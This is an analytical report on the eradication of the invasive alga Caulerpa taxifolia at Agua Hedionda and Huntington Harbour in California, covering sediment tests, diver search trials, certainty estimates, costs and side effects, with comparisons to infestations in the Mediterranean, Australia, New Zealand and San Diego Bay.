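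Anderson, Tan and colleagues (2005), in *Use of Sediment Bioassays to Verify Efficacy of Caulerpa taxifolia Eradication Treatments*, note that the laboratory fragments were small and loose. A rooted plant might need longer exposure, and organic matter in the mud would use up some of the chlorine. Before it mixed with the water under the sheet, the 5% solution contained roughly 50,000 ppm, 400 times the lethal concentration of 125 ppm. But the divers' rule required only that some chlorine remain after a day, and a detectable trace could be far below the lethal concentration.

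California Sea Grant's *A Study of the Basic Biology of California's Caulerpa taxifolia* describes Williams's experiments as the only quantitative information available on whether the eradication was working. The experiments were the main evidence on dose, but SCCAT also checked under the sheets for living alga.

### Testing mud from under the tarps

SCCAT waited until December 2001 to check, because lifting a sheet too early might have released living fragments. Divers pushed plastic tubes 10 cm wide into the seabed under the sheets to collect intact mud cores 20 cm deep. They sampled the largest and densest colonies, choosing three at random from each of four treatment seasons. The 72 cores included eight from under sheets where divers had never added chlorine and 16 controls from seabed without the alga.

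The researchers kept the cores under lamps in artificial seawater at about 18 °C for 76 days, then sieved the mud. The labels did not show which treatment a core had received, so knowing the treatment could not influence what the researchers recorded. They planted live alga in the control cores to check that it could grow under these conditions.

No alga grew from the treated cores. In the controls, planted pieces that had a frond grew by 1 to 2 cm a day. Divers took another 20 cores in August 2002, and again the treated ones produced no alga, this time over 108 days.

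The cores from under unchlorinated sheets produced no alga either. Darkness and stagnant water may have been enough to kill it there, so the test can't show how much the chlorine contributed.

The controls also showed that the test could miss living pieces of runner without fronds. Such pieces hardly grew when planted, and only one core containing one produced new growth. Yet a buried piece without fronds is what one would expect to survive a treatment that bleaches everything above the mud. In the August test, four of the five controls failed at first. The researchers replanted those four in November, and 24 days later two had grown and the other two had only stayed green. The cores were also a tiny sample, and those taken from under the sheets in December covered less than half a square metre in total.

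Tests in the lagoon itself gave better evidence. In April 2002, the contractor, Merkel & Associates, cut round openings in sheets of various ages and began monitoring the exposed seabed. Woodfield and Merkel (2006), in *Eradication and Surveillance of Caulerpa taxifolia within Agua Hedionda Lagoon, Carlsbad, California*, report that no alga had grown back in three and a half years. That is long enough to reveal slow regrowth from buried holdfasts like that seen at Port-Cros.

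In September 2002 the Los Angeles Times reported living alga in one of 16 treated patches. That finding is hard to reconcile with these results, and Woodfield and Merkel don't mention it. If the newspaper was right, the treatment occasionally failed, and the campaign depended on repeated searches to catch the failures.

### The decline at both sites

Divers found less alga at Agua Hedionda in each successive period. The Society for Ecological Restoration's *Eradication of the Invasive Seaweed Caulerpa Taxifolia from Agua Hedionda Lagoon* gives matching figures for Huntington Harbour from autumn 2001.

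| Survey period | Agua Hedionda, alga found (m²) | Huntington Harbour, alga found (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2000 | 1,047 | No comparable figure |
| Spring and summer 2001 | 308 | No comparable figure |
| Autumn 2001 | 33.6 | 9.9 |
| Winter 2001–02 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Spring 2002 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Summer 2002 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Autumn 2002 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2003 to 2005 | 0 | 0 |

Divers treated the alga as they found it, so the 308 m² in 2001 was mostly alga they had missed the year before or new growth. The last find at Agua Hedionda was on 11 September 2002, and the last at Huntington Harbour was in November.

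The starting figure is an estimate. An earlier report by the same contractor gives 1,076 m², and the Society for Ecological Restoration gives 0.13 ha, which may include the patches found in 2001. The alga was scattered over about 42 ha of the lagoon's inner basin, roughly 400 times the area it actually covered. The contractor thought it had probably been growing there for at least four years before anyone noticed, more than 80 times as long as the 17 days between discovery and treatment.

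At Huntington Harbour, the alga grew as hundreds of small, scattered plants in two artificial ponds and a neighbouring channel. Nobody could measure the area it covered at the start, only an affected area of a little over a hectare, so its percentage decline can't be calculated. The California Coastal Commission says the treatment there ran from the winter of 2000 to April 2001. That start is several months later than the July start in Anderson's timeline, and it fits the newspaper report that the work was waiting for money. Surveys in summer 2001 found that the treatment had worked in all but a few cases, but also found alga in parts of the ponds that divers had not treated.

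### Searching for the last pieces

From autumn 2001, most of the work was searching. A boat used satellite positioning to lay lines across the lagoon, and divers swam along them side by side, 1 m apart, slowing in murky water or thick eelgrass. One full survey of Agua Hedionda took about 590 miles (950 km) of swimming, and one of Huntington Harbour about 50 miles (80 km). The contractor also tried towing divers and cameras behind boats and scanning the seabed with a laser, but found swimming better for spotting very small plants.

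In April 2003, SCCAT drafted a rule for declaring success. Divers would have to survey the lagoon for two full growing seasons (summer and autumn) without finding the alga, and then for a third to make sure. A single find would restart the three-year count. The rule relied on the alga's fast growth, since a patch too small to see one summer should be obvious by the next.

The contractor used the hidden plastic *Caulerpa* to measure how much the divers missed. Woodfield and Merkel (2004) give results for the third year of the campaign, and their 2006 report covers the fifth. The trials took place in Snug Harbor, where the water was fairly clear, and off Bristol Cove, where it was often murky.

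| Survey | Found in Snug Harbor | Found off Bristol Cove |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2002 | 77% | 47% |
| Summer 2003 | 55% | 52% |
| Summer 2005 | 66% | 52% |
| Autumn 2005 | 58% | 48% |

Trained divers could miss half of the small plants, so a single survey with no finds was weak evidence that the alga was gone. But over the whole programme, the divers found 87% of the plastic patches that were half a metre wide and 89 of the 90 that were 1 m wide.

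### What the certainty figures mean

Between autumn 2002 and autumn 2005, divers completed seven full surveys of Agua Hedionda without finding the alga. The contractor used the trials with plastic plants to calculate a 97.71% certainty of eradication under the worst conditions (small patches and poor visibility) and 99.86% under average conditions. For Huntington Harbour, the figure was 99.99% under all conditions.

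A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the chance that all seven Agua Hedionda surveys would miss a single surviving patch. Suppose that each survey had the same probability p of finding the patch, and that the surveys were independent, so that missing it once made another miss no more likely. One survey then misses the patch with probability 1 − p, and all seven miss it with probability (1 − p)^7.

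A certainty of 97.71% leaves a probability of 0.0229 that all seven surveys miss the patch. The probability that a single survey misses it is the seventh root of 0.0229, or about 0.58, so p is about 0.42. For 99.86%, the probability of seven misses is 0.0014, and p is about 0.61. These values are close to the rates at which divers found small plastic plants. The same formula roughly reproduces the contractor's earlier estimate that 99% certainty would take between four and seven clean surveys. It gives four surveys for a find rate of 77% and slightly more than seven for a find rate of 47%.

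Strictly, this is the probability of finding one particular patch at least once, which is not the same as the probability that the lagoon is clear. If ten patches had survived, the probability of finding all ten under the worst conditions would be 0.9771^10, or about 79%. (Finding even one of them would have restarted the clock, however, so several survivors would have been harder to overlook altogether.)

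The probability that the lagoon is clear also depends on how likely a survivor seemed before the surveys. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that one patch had survived should lower that to about 2% after seven clean surveys, while someone who started at 90% should lower it to about 17%.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. The same divers using the same method will tend to miss the same plants repeatedly, such as those growing deep in eelgrass or in a crevice. They can't see a holdfast buried in mud until it sends up a shoot. If there were a 5% chance that a surviving patch was somewhere the divers could never see it, even a hundred surveys would have at least a 5% chance of missing it.

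The trials may also have overstated the find rate. In 2005, after heavy rain and red tides had thinned the eelgrass, the contractor placed all the plastic plants on bare seabed, where they were easier to see. The summer 2003 survey left out a recently dredged part of the outer basin, although other divers had searched it separately.

The alga's growth, however, would make a missed patch easier to find over time. The calculation treats a patch as equally hard to find in each survey, but small patches widen quickly in summer. A plant that divers missed in autumn 2002 would have had three summers to grow past the size that they almost always found. This is better evidence of eradication than the precision of the contractor's figures. It is weakest for a buried or badly damaged piece that had not yet started growing, but no regrowth of that kind had appeared at the openings in the sheets.

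### The declaration of July 2006

The firm that treated the alga also searched for survivors and calculated the certainty, so it made sense for someone else to make the final decision. The Southern California Caulerpa Action Team (SCCAT) submitted a recommendation to the California Department of Fish and Game, which accepted it. On 12 July 2006, the agencies announced in a joint news release, SCCAT's *Caulerpa Taxifolia Eradication* (2006), that the alga had been eradicated at both sites.

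In the release, a senior official of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration said the alga would have "irreversibly changed" California's coastal ecosystem. Nobody could know this, and the alga was already thinning out along parts of the Mediterranean coast. The eradication was still unusual, and James Carlton, a marine scientist who visited both sites soon after the discovery, told the Los Angeles Times (2006) that people used to call such eradications impossible.

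The declaration covered only the two known infestations. Aquarium owners could release the alga again, so the contractor set aside money for another full survey of Agua Hedionda in late 2007.

### What it cost

Published costs of the eradication range from $3.34 million to $7.6 million, mainly because they cover different things. The lowest figure covers the contractor's work at Agua Hedionda from June 2000 to December 2005, but leaves out staff time and other contributions from the agencies, the University of California, the lagoon foundation and the power company.

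The contractor's work cost about $1.1 million in the first year, $0.8 million in the second and $0.6 million in the third, by which time it was almost entirely surveying. In 2005, when there was no alga left to treat, it still cost $524,000. About $1.4 million of the $3.34 million, or more than 40%, was spent after the last find. Ending the work when the alga was no longer seen would have cost much less, but there would have been little evidence that the campaign had succeeded.

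The work at Huntington Harbour cost another $650,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Harbor declared free of dangerous seaweed*. This brings the direct cost at the two sites to about $4 million.

The California Water Boards and the Society for Ecological Restoration put the cost of the whole southern California programme at $7 million. The Water Boards' list of funding includes work that the contractor's total leaves out, such as public education, removing the tarps, and about $600,000 to develop methods for treating the alga on the open coast. The listed contributions add up to about $8.7 million, but $1.1 million of this is a federal grant that reached the project through the state water board, so the list probably counts it twice. Counting it once gives $7.64 million, which matches the $7.6 million in NEMESIS's *Species Regional Summary*.

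The Southern California Wetlands Recovery Project's *Agua Hedionda Caulerpa Taxifolia Eradication Program* lists $6 million for Agua Hedionda alone. This figure is the hardest to interpret. It may include outreach and agency contributions, but the entry has no breakdown.

### Side effects

The treatment was designed to kill everything under the sheets, including native eelgrass. By late 2002, the sheets, pipes and bags covered about 2.3 acres (0.9 ha) of seabed at Agua Hedionda, nearly seven times the area of the alga that divers had found there. They covered another 2.1 acres at Huntington Harbour, where the treatment could do less harm because the treated area had no eelgrass and most of the fish in the ponds were non-native species or game fish that residents had introduced.

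The sediment cores gave some reason to expect recovery. Eelgrass seedlings sprouted from nearly all the treated cores taken in December 2001, at densities equivalent to 125 to 400 per square metre. This surprised Anderson and colleagues, because eelgrass seeds usually sprout within months and some had been under a sheet for a long time. The cores also contained worms, bivalves and other small animals, which had either survived the chlorine or burrowed in from the sides afterwards.

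Douglas and colleagues warned that loose pieces of the sheets could wash up on beaches or that birds and marine mammals might mistake them for food. But mud was burying the sheets, and animals and eelgrass might settle on top. Removing the sheets would kill anything that had settled there, stir up silt and perhaps expose living alga. SCCAT therefore left the sheets in place until it was satisfied that the alga underneath was dead, and planned to remove them in late summer and autumn 2006.

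The eradication work also restricted public use of the lagoon. From June 2002, the rules banned fishing and anchoring throughout the inner basin, limited boat wakes to 30 cm and closed most of Snug Harbor. Staff who logged traffic that summer counted at most six vessels an hour, and the contractor estimated that the restrictions affected fewer than ten a day. The contractor acknowledged that this estimate left out people who stayed away because of the rules. The city began reopening areas in stages after SCCAT recommended it in November 2002, but the ban on anchoring in the inner basin was still in force in early 2006.

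## What happened when the alga or a close relative was found elsewhere?

Monaco and Carlsbad differed in more than the speed of the response. Carlsbad's alga grew in a sheltered lagoon, and the Californians could learn from the Mediterranean's example. Other places where people found the aquarium strain or one of its relatives give a better idea of what a fast response can achieve. Some teams acted quickly and still struggled, and in some places the alga died back even though people did little.

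### Port-Cros and its neighbours

Divers first found the aquarium strain at Port-Cros, an island off Provence, in 1994 and at neighbouring Porquerolles in 1995. The national park at Port-Cros began removing the alga from its own waters straight away. It started work around Porquerolles only in 2004, when it gained a role there under Natura 2000, the European Union's network of protected sites. By then the alga occupied too much seabed to be eradicated completely, according to *Définition d’une politique et d’une stratégie globale de gestion concertées* (Barcelo, Cottalorda and colleagues, 2016).

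By 2015, divers had seen none of the alga at Port-Cros for three years, while the park considered it uncontrollable in the north and east of Porquerolles. The same park had used much the same methods on both islands, so comparing them is a better test of the effect of delay than comparing Monaco with Carlsbad. The general decline of the alga after 2003 can't easily explain the difference, since it should have helped both islands. But it is unclear how much alga each island had at the start, and Porquerolles may have had more.

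Removal at Port-Cros started early, but the park's heaviest period of work, from 2002 to 2006, began eight years after the first removals. The main infestation was in the bay of Port-Man, which is sheltered from the mistral, the region's strong northerly wind. Several hundred boats visit the bay each year, and nobody checks their anchors and chains for the alga.

In 2007, divers began searching Port-Man every June as well as every autumn. In June they could find colonies that had been too small to see the previous autumn and remove them before anchors tore them up in the summer. From then on they found only a few small colonies and regrowing cuttings, and the campaigns needed fewer people and less money. The June searches may explain the improvement, but the alga was also thinning out along the coast by then, so anchors were presumably bringing in fewer pieces.

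In autumn 2015, about 20 divers searched 20 ha at Port-Cros over four days, spending a total of 97 hours under water. To search that area in lines a metre apart, as the Californian divers did, they would have had to swim 200 km at about 2 km an hour, which is fast for a careful search. The Port-Cros divers therefore probably looked less closely than the Californians, so their searches that found nothing are weaker evidence that the alga has gone.

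On the nearby mainland, early finds of the aquarium strain at La Londe-les-Maures needed very little work. The town's environment officer looks for invasive species each summer when he puts out and takes in the buoys of a 3 ha underwater trail. He found the strain in 2011 and again in 2014, on less than a square metre each time, and it was carefully removed. He saw none in 2015, but the second removal was still too recent to count as a proven success.

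Le Pradet, near Toulon, waited longer to act but still kept the alga under control. The alga had been in its bay since 2001, and the town began yearly removals in 2004. In 2015, about a dozen divers spent four days there, found the alga starting to grow in two places, and cut it out by hand.

Port-Cros National Park made occasional checks on the neighbouring Île du Levant and trained divers from the island's missile-testing centre, but no lasting campaign followed. Nobody has known the state of the alga there since 2008. Gaps like this make the effects of delay hard to study, because people who do nothing about the alga usually don't measure it either.

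### Mallorca and Croatia

In Mallorca, the aquarium strain was found in 1992 at Cala d'Or, an inlet on the south-east coast. The Balearic programme of repeated removal contained the alga but did not eradicate it, and may have limited its spread until the wider decline set in. Without a similar untreated inlet for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much the programme achieved.

Divers in Croatia first found the alga in 1994, in Stari Grad Bay on the island of Hvar. It then appeared at two sites further north, near the islands of Krk and Rab. Teams sucked it up with pumps or smothered it under black plastic, and Barcelo and colleagues mention that Port-Cros and Croatia exchanged techniques. The plastic worked better on the small stands than on the larger one at Stari Grad. The alga later declined in Croatia too, so it is again hard to separate the effect of treatment from the general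 decline.

### Salt and fresh water in Australia

Officials in New South Wales first identified the alga in 2000, the same year it was identified in California, but by then it had probably been spreading unnoticed for years. Their most successful treatment was coarse sea salt, spread thickly over the seabed. The salt kills the plants by drawing water out of them, then dissolves without leaving a poison behind.

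Glasby, Creese and a colleague tested different doses of salt and found that about 50 kg per square metre worked well, which is 500 tonnes per hectare. Salt could therefore clear a patch near a boat ramp or mooring, where boats might pick up pieces and carry them elsewhere, but it could not realistically clear a whole estuary. Faster decisions after 2000 would probably not have helped much, because most of the delay came before anyone had identified the alga.

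In South Australia, the alga turned up in 2002 in West Lakes, an artificial lake in the suburbs of Adelaide, and in the Port River, the tidal estuary into which the lake drains. Muñoz, the Carlsbad planner, writes in the San Diego Reader that people blamed aquarium releases there too.

Gates control the flow of seawater through West Lakes, so the authorities could shut out the sea and fill the lake with fresh water, in which the alga can't survive. This eradicated it from the lake but also killed other marine life. They couldn't do the same in the Port River, where the alga persisted and they turned to containment. The discoveries came at about the same time, so the different results are probably due to the ability to close off the lake rather than to differences in speed.

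### A release in Japan that winter killed

A public aquarium at Notojima, on the Sea of Japan, accidentally released the aquarium strain in the early 1990s. Barcelo and colleagues report that the alga died in the winter cold. The museum's staff in Monaco had expected the same to happen there in 1984.

Laboratory work on Californian fragments suggests that the staff in Monaco were close to being right. Water only a few degrees colder than Monaco's in winter left the fragments unable to regrow, so a small difference in temperature may have determined whether doing nothing was harmless. Nobody could have relied on this finding in advance, because the experiments took place only after the alga had reached California.

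### New Zealand since 2021

New Zealand has a large and continuing invasion of two small Indo-Pacific relatives of the alga, *Caulerpa brachypus* and *Caulerpa parvifolia*. They were found in mid-2021 at Great Barrier Island, north-east of Auckland. New Zealanders call both species exotic caulerpa. Boats spread them in the same way as they spread the aquarium strain.

Muñoz is very critical of the government's early response. He joined a video call with its biosecurity staff and urged them to inspect anchors, check aquaria on large yachts and ban anchoring in infested waters. They replied that their species differed from California's and that an anchoring ban went too far. After consulting experts, they had also concluded that the infestation was too large to eradicate. Official signs told boat owners who pulled up a piece of the weed to "Chuck It Straight Back".

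In August 2023, Muñoz and other veterans of the Carlsbad campaign toured the affected coast after Nicola MacDonald, a leader of the Māori tribe Ngāti Manuhiri, asked for their help. They argued against the signs, and months later officials changed the message to "Bag It and Bin It". The first message had some logic, since a fragment dropped back into an infested bay adds little, while one that travels on a boat may start a new colony, but bagging the fragment prevents both.

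Muñoz was recommending his own team's approach, so he is not a neutral witness. He also leaves out the limits on anchoring and fishing that the government had imposed in infested harbours at Great Barrier in September 2021. He may be right that New Zealand lost valuable time, but he doesn't say how much weed there was in 2021, so we can't tell from his account whether faster action would have eradicated it.

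The weed had reached the Bay of Islands, on the Northland coast, by May 2023. It now covers the equivalent of more than 1,100 rugby fields at Great Barrier, according to *Invasive Caulerpa seaweed reaches Whangārei Harbour for first time, horrifying locals* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026). That is roughly 800 to 1,100 ha, depending on whether one counts the areas behind the goal lines, and it may include bare seabed between patches. The weed was still spreading across the upper North Island in June 2026, according to *Invasive Seaweed Threatens Northern Waters As Authorities Urge Boaties To Act* (Husband, 2026).

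The government's policy now includes large-scale removal. In 2024 the government set aside NZ$10 million for three tools. One kills the weed with ultraviolet light, another seals chlorine over it, and the third is a remote-controlled dredge that cuts through the mats and sucks the pieces to the surface. The dredge was the last to be ready. The New Zealand Government's *$6 million caulerpa removal tool shows promise in Northland* (2026) describes its trials at Omākiwi Cove in the Bay of Islands.

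Engineers conceived the dredge when the weed blanketed this cove, but by the trials in mid-2026 most of it had died back, leaving only sparse patches. The trials showed how much seabed the machine can cover in a day, but not whether it clears dense weed without scattering fragments, which was one of the Californians' worries about dredging. The biosecurity minister, Andrew Hoggard, says the machine is ready if dense weed returns. At least in this cove, the slow development of a removal tool has so far done less harm than people might have expected.

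A find in June 2026 closely resembled Monaco's in 1984. On 4 June, Northland Regional Council's divers on a routine survey found about one square metre of exotic caulerpa in Smugglers Bay, at the entrance to Whangārei Harbour. They came back the next day, fixed a mat over the patch and put chlorine underneath. On 12 June they lifted the mat and confirmed that the weed was dead. They had found no more in the bay.

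In Northland Regional Council's *Small patch of exotic Caulerpa detected and treated in Whangārei Harbour* (2026), councillor Jack Craw attributes the early find to regular surveillance and the council's own dive team. Monaco had neither in 1984. Craw thinks people brought the weed, because it doesn't drift far on its own. Smugglers Bay is a popular stop for boats travelling between Auckland and the Bay of Islands, so another boat could easily bring more.

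It is too early to call the treatment a success. The mat was left in place for a week, compared with years for the Californian sheets. At Port-Cros, new shoots of the aquarium strain appeared three years after a treatment. The council plans further searches.

### A different species in California

California banned *Caulerpa taxifolia* and eight related species in 2001 but not *Caulerpa prolifera*, the species native to the Mediterranean, so aquarium owners in most of the state could still keep it legally. Divers found *C. prolifera* in Newport Bay in 2021 and in San Diego Bay in September 2023. The most likely source is emptied aquaria.

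A 2023 law extended the ban to the whole genus, a step that federal regulators had rejected in 1999. Anyone who possesses, sells or transports any *Caulerpa* in California now risks a fine of $500 to $10,000, according to Coronado Times' *Port receives $200,000 grant to mitigate Caulerpa prolifera algae* (2026). By 2024, SCCAT was also working with eBay, Amazon and other online retailers to stop sales to Californians.

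Detection depended less on luck than it had at Carlsbad. After that eradication, regulators required surveys for *Caulerpa* before and after underwater construction or dredging between Morro Bay and the Mexican border. These surveys led to both finds. The one in San Diego Bay resulted from a plan to replace a dock in the Coronado Cays, a waterfront housing development.

The response in San Diego Bay began immediately. The Port of San Diego provided about $92,000 for the first treatments and surveys, and the port and the city of Coronado declared emergencies, which made it easier to get grants. Divers covered every patch they knew of with sealed sheets. At least until summer 2024 they used no chlorine, so the treatment relied on the sheets cutting off light, oxygen and water flow.

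By January 2026, divers had found about 11,300 square feet (1,050 m²) of the alga in the bay, almost exactly as much as divers found at Agua Hedionda in summer 2000. But the southern part of San Diego Bay covers about 3,000 acres (1,200 ha), nearly 30 times as much as the infested basin at Agua Hedionda, so divers have far more seabed to search. In 2024, officials restricted boating, fishing and anchoring only in the infested areas. This limited the disruption to the bay's many users but left more chances for fragments to travel.

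Surveys in April and August 2025 found small new patches near a wildlife refuge. The authorities require two years without a find before they declare eradication, so they can't declare it before August 2027. The new patches don't mean the campaign is failing, because divers at Carlsbad's Agua Hedionda lagoon found the last alga 27 months after its discovery there, and the August 2025 find came after 23 months. Funders have committed $3.1 million so far, close to what the contractor's work at Agua Hedionda cost over five and a half years.

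Newport Bay is a clearer warning, because the response there contained the alga, at least for a time, but did not eradicate it as quickly as at Carlsbad. In 2024, Muñoz presented the response as further proof that early detection and rapid action work, but in January 2026, more than four years after the first find, teams were still dealing with infestations in the bay.

### A related variety on the French coast

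Meinesz has again seen an invasion near its start. In June 2025, he and Coralie Meinesz, who works for the environment service of the Alpes-Maritimes department, found *C. taxifolia* var. *distichophylla*, the variety from Western Australia, while snorkelling in the Bay of Villefranche to survey seagrass. The nearest previous record was more than 500 km away.

Six surveys between 21 June and 4 July covered 4 km of shore. The variety grew along about 600 m of it, only on dead seagrass beds and in water up to 5 m deep. Its colonies were scattered over two or three hectares. There were more than a hundred, each smaller than 0.1 m², so together they probably covered around 10 m².

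The plants had long new runners growing from older parts, which suggests that they had survived at least one winter. They had therefore probably gone unnoticed for more than six months, even though Meinesz had for years been asking divers in France to look out for this variety. A boat probably brought the alga, since more than 400 anchor in the bay on some summer days.

The paper on the discovery, published in July 2026, describes mapping, photographs and 20 preserved specimens. It doesn't mention any removal attempt or action by the authorities. It recommends making aquarium keepers more aware of the risk, but does not recommend an eradication campaign. In 1991, by contrast, Meinesz went to Paris to demand urgent studies.

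There are reasonable arguments for leaving the variety alone. So many scattered colonies may mean there is a larger, undiscovered one nearby. Meinesz also thinks the pattern fits sexual reproduction better than the simultaneous arrival of many fragments, although nobody has observed this variety reproducing sexually. If he is right, cutting out the visible plants might not be enough. Boats could also bring the variety back from ten other Mediterranean countries where it is established.

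The bay's history is another reason. The aquarium strain arrived there in 1992 and spread to nearly 176 ha by 2004, but only a few scattered plants remain. *C. cylindracea* arrived in 1999 and grew so densely in places that a square metre held up to a kilometre of runners. In 2025, the surveyors saw only one plant of it along 6 km of seabed. Meinesz thinks the new variety may also spread quickly and then collapse.

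On the other hand, removal would be unusually cheap now. The colonies are few, small and shallow enough for snorkellers to see, and the Port-Cros divers have controlled a similar number of colonies spread over a hectare. The variety can cover the whole seabed in places and harm the small animals that live there. It would also be unwise to rely on a decline that nobody can explain and that could take a decade or more to happen.

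### The cases compared

In the table, "fast, unfinished" means people acted promptly but the alga was still present at the latest report. "Slow, little alga left" means the alga died back without early eradication, though it may have done damage in the meantime. A dash means there is no clear figure.

| Place and year found | Size when found | Time to action | Enclosed? | Method | Latest outcome | Cost |
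|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port-Cros, 1994 | – | Same year | No | Removal by divers, copper | None seen from 2013 to 2015, after 18 years of removals | – |
| Porquerolles, 1995 | – | 9 years | No | Removal at chosen sites | Out of control in places (2015) | – |
| La Londe, 2011 and 2014 | Under 1 m² each | Prompt | No | Careful removal | None seen in 2015 | – |
| Le Pradet, 2001 | – | 3 years | No | Yearly removal by divers | Under control (2015) | – |
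| Cala d'Or, 1992 | – | – | Partly | Hand removal, pumps | Contained, then retreating | About €60,000 a year for the Balearics |
| Croatia, 1994 | – | – | Partly | Pumps, black plastic | Retreating | – |
| New South Wales, 2000 | Several estuaries | – | Partly | Salt | Local control only | – |
| West Lakes, 2002 | – | – | Yes | Fresh water | Eradicated | – |
| Notojima, early 1990s | – | No action needed | No | None | Slow, little alga left: died in winter | – |
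| Great Barrier Island, 2021 | – | Local limits within months | No | Restrictions on boats and fishing | Over 1,100 rugby fields (2026) | NZ$10 million for tools nationally |
| Omākiwi Cove, by 2023 | – | Dredge trials in 2026 | No | Dredge trials | Slow, little alga left | NZ$6 million for the dredge |
| Smugglers Bay, 2026 | 1 m² | 1 day | No | Mat and chlorine | No more found by 12 June | – |
| Newport Bay, 2021 | – | Prompt | Partly | Containment | Fast, unfinished (2026) | – |
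| San Diego Bay, 2023 | About 1,050 m² found by 2026 | Immediate | Partly | Sealed sheets | Fast, unfinished (2026) | $3.1 million committed |
| Villefranche, aquarium strain, 1992 | – | – | No | – | Slow, little alga left | – |
| Villefranche, new variety, 2025 | About 10 m² | No action reported | No | None reported | Present (2025) | – |

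## How much of the difference between Monaco and California was due to speed?

Speed was only part of the difference. California also had a sheltered lagoon, an early warning and ready money. James Carlton, who visited both Californian sites, gave the usual explanation in the Los Angeles Times' *Biologists Score Rare Victory Under the Sea*. He said the patch off Monaco was smaller than the one at Carlsbad ("You could swim around it in a minute"), but agencies passed the problem around while it grew to the size of a football field, whereas the Californians acted at once and succeeded. Much of this account is right, but the alga off Monaco already covered more than a football field when the first agency heard about it, and California took longer than Monaco to notice its own infestation.

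### The dates side by side

| Stage | Monaco and France | Agua Hedionda, California |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Probably 1982 to 1984 | 1996 or earlier |
| First sighting | 1984, about 1 m² | 12 June 2000, about 1,047 m² |
| Recognition of the threat | August 1989 | By 15 June 2000 |
| Decision to eradicate | None, though scientists called for one in December 1991 | By 18 June 2000 |
| First treatment | Scattered attempts without firm dates; state research on methods from 1992 | 29 June 2000 |
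| Last find | None, because the alga is still there | 11 September 2002 |

*Rapid response to non-indigenous species*, a review by two Canadian government scientists (Locke and Hanson, 2009), says the museum acquired its cuttings in 1982. If so, the alga had been in the sea for at most two years when the museum employee saw it. At Carlsbad, according to Woodfield and Merkel, it had probably been growing for at least four years when it was found. On these estimates, Monaco's detection delay was at most about half of California's.

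The big difference in speed came after the alga was sighted. Recognising the threat took three days in California and five years at Monaco. Verlaque and Fritayre (1994) describe the alga's presence at Monaco as confidential until 1989. The treatment date for California is only the date work began. Locke and Hanson write that divers had treated all the known patches by September 2000, which is earlier than Susan Williams's account suggests.

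### How large was each infestation?

In 2000, the alga at Carlsbad covered about a thousand times as much seabed as the patch at Monaco had in 1984, but only about a tenth of the hectare that Meinesz saw at Monaco in 1989. California's problem therefore looks easier than Monaco's in 1989.

California, however, had much more seabed to search than Monaco had in 1989, although it had less alga to kill. Divers have to kill the alga in the covered area, but they have to search the whole affected area. Below the museum the alga grew densely, so the affected area was probably not much larger than the covered area. At Carlsbad the patches were scattered over 42 ha, more than the 30 ha around Monaco in late 1991.

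The infestation at Cala d'Or, an inlet in Mallorca, was smaller than Carlsbad's in both the area affected and the area covered. When divers found the alga there, it affected 2 ha but covered only 200 m², according to *Presence of the green alga Caulerpa taxifolia*, and it was probably two or three years old. Years of removal never eradicated it, so a small infestation did not guarantee success. California's use of sheets and chlorine and its years of paid searching probably mattered a good deal.

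### How fast the alga doubled

The published areas give a rough idea of how much the alga spread with each year of delay. If an area grows from A₁ to A₂ in t months at a steady proportional rate, its doubling time is t × ln 2 ÷ ln(A₂ ÷ A₁). Between 1984 and 1989 the area covered by the alga grew ten-thousandfold, which is 13.3 doublings in 60 months, or one every 4.5 months.

| Period | Growth in area | Doubling time | Growth per year | What one year's delay added at the start |
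|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 1989 | 1 m² to 1 ha | 4.5 months | 6.3 times | 5 m² |
| 1989 to 1994 | 1 ha to 1,500 ha | About 6 months | 4.3 times | 3.3 ha |
| 1994 to 2000 | 1,500 ha to 13,100 ha | 23 months | 1.4 times | 650 ha |

The alga's proportional growth rate fell, but each year of delay added more hectares than the last. In 1984, waiting a year would have turned one square metre into about six, which a couple of divers could still have dealt with. At that rate, the alga would have covered about 1,600 m² by 1988, so the year before Meinesz's dive added roughly 8,400 m², eight times the total area of alga at Carlsbad. Monaco could have waited nearly four years after the first sighting and still had no more alga to kill than California did.

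The two populations also seem to have grown at similar speeds. Monaco's covered about 1,600 m² four years after the first sighting, and Carlsbad's covered 1,047 m² at least four years after its arrival. But Woodfield and Merkel don't explain how they estimated the age of the Carlsbad alga. If they used Mediterranean growth rates, the comparison is partly circular.

California took 17 days to act. It probably didn't need to move that fast, but it was important that it acted within months. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, two months of growth would have added about a third to the alga. At the summer rates measured at Cap Martin, the alga would have doubled or tripled, but even then it would have covered no more than about 3,500 m². A year's delay would have been more serious, because it would have left about 6,600 m² to treat and allowed another summer in which boats could carry pieces out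 of the lagoon.

### Why these figures are rough

The starting figure of one square metre comes from memory, but an error in it would change little. If the patch had covered 10 m², the doubling time up to 1989 would be 6 months instead of 4.5.

The averages don't show how much the growth rate of the known area varied. The Basque science magazine Elhuyar gives 3 ha at the end of 1990, 30 ha a year later and 427 ha at the end of 1992. The known area doubled every 3.4 months over those two years, but only about every 13 months from then until the end of 1994. The alga's spread is unlikely to have sped up and slowed down so sharply. Presumably, the information campaign that began in 1991 had uncovered many older colonies.

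The 1989 figure is for a hectare covered mostly by the alga, while the 1994 figure of 1,500 ha is for the whole affected area. If the alga covered a tenth of that area, it would have doubled about every 8 months between 1989 and 1994.

Most of the seaweed's growth off Monaco before 1989 must have come from loose pieces, some of which may have been new arrivals from the museum's tanks. A single round patch would have had to advance about 11 m a year in every direction to fill a hectare in five years, far faster than the colonies at Cap Martin spread.

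### What weed campaigns on land suggest

*When is eradication of exotic pest plants a realistic goal?* (Rejmánek and Pitcairn, 2002) compared California's attempts to eradicate land and freshwater weeds. The European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO) summarises the success rates it found by gross infestation area, the area that people have to search. For the alga, the corresponding measure is the affected area.

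| Area to search | Share of infestations eradicated | The alga at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 ha | Almost all | Monaco until about 1989 |
| 1 to 100 ha | About 30% | Monaco and Cap Martin in 1990 (3 ha), the coast around Monaco in 1991 (30 ha), Agua Hedionda in 2000 (42 ha) |
| 100 to 1,000 ha | About 25% | The French coast in late 1992 (over 400 ha) |
| Over 1,000 ha | Very few, if any | The Mediterranean from 1993 |

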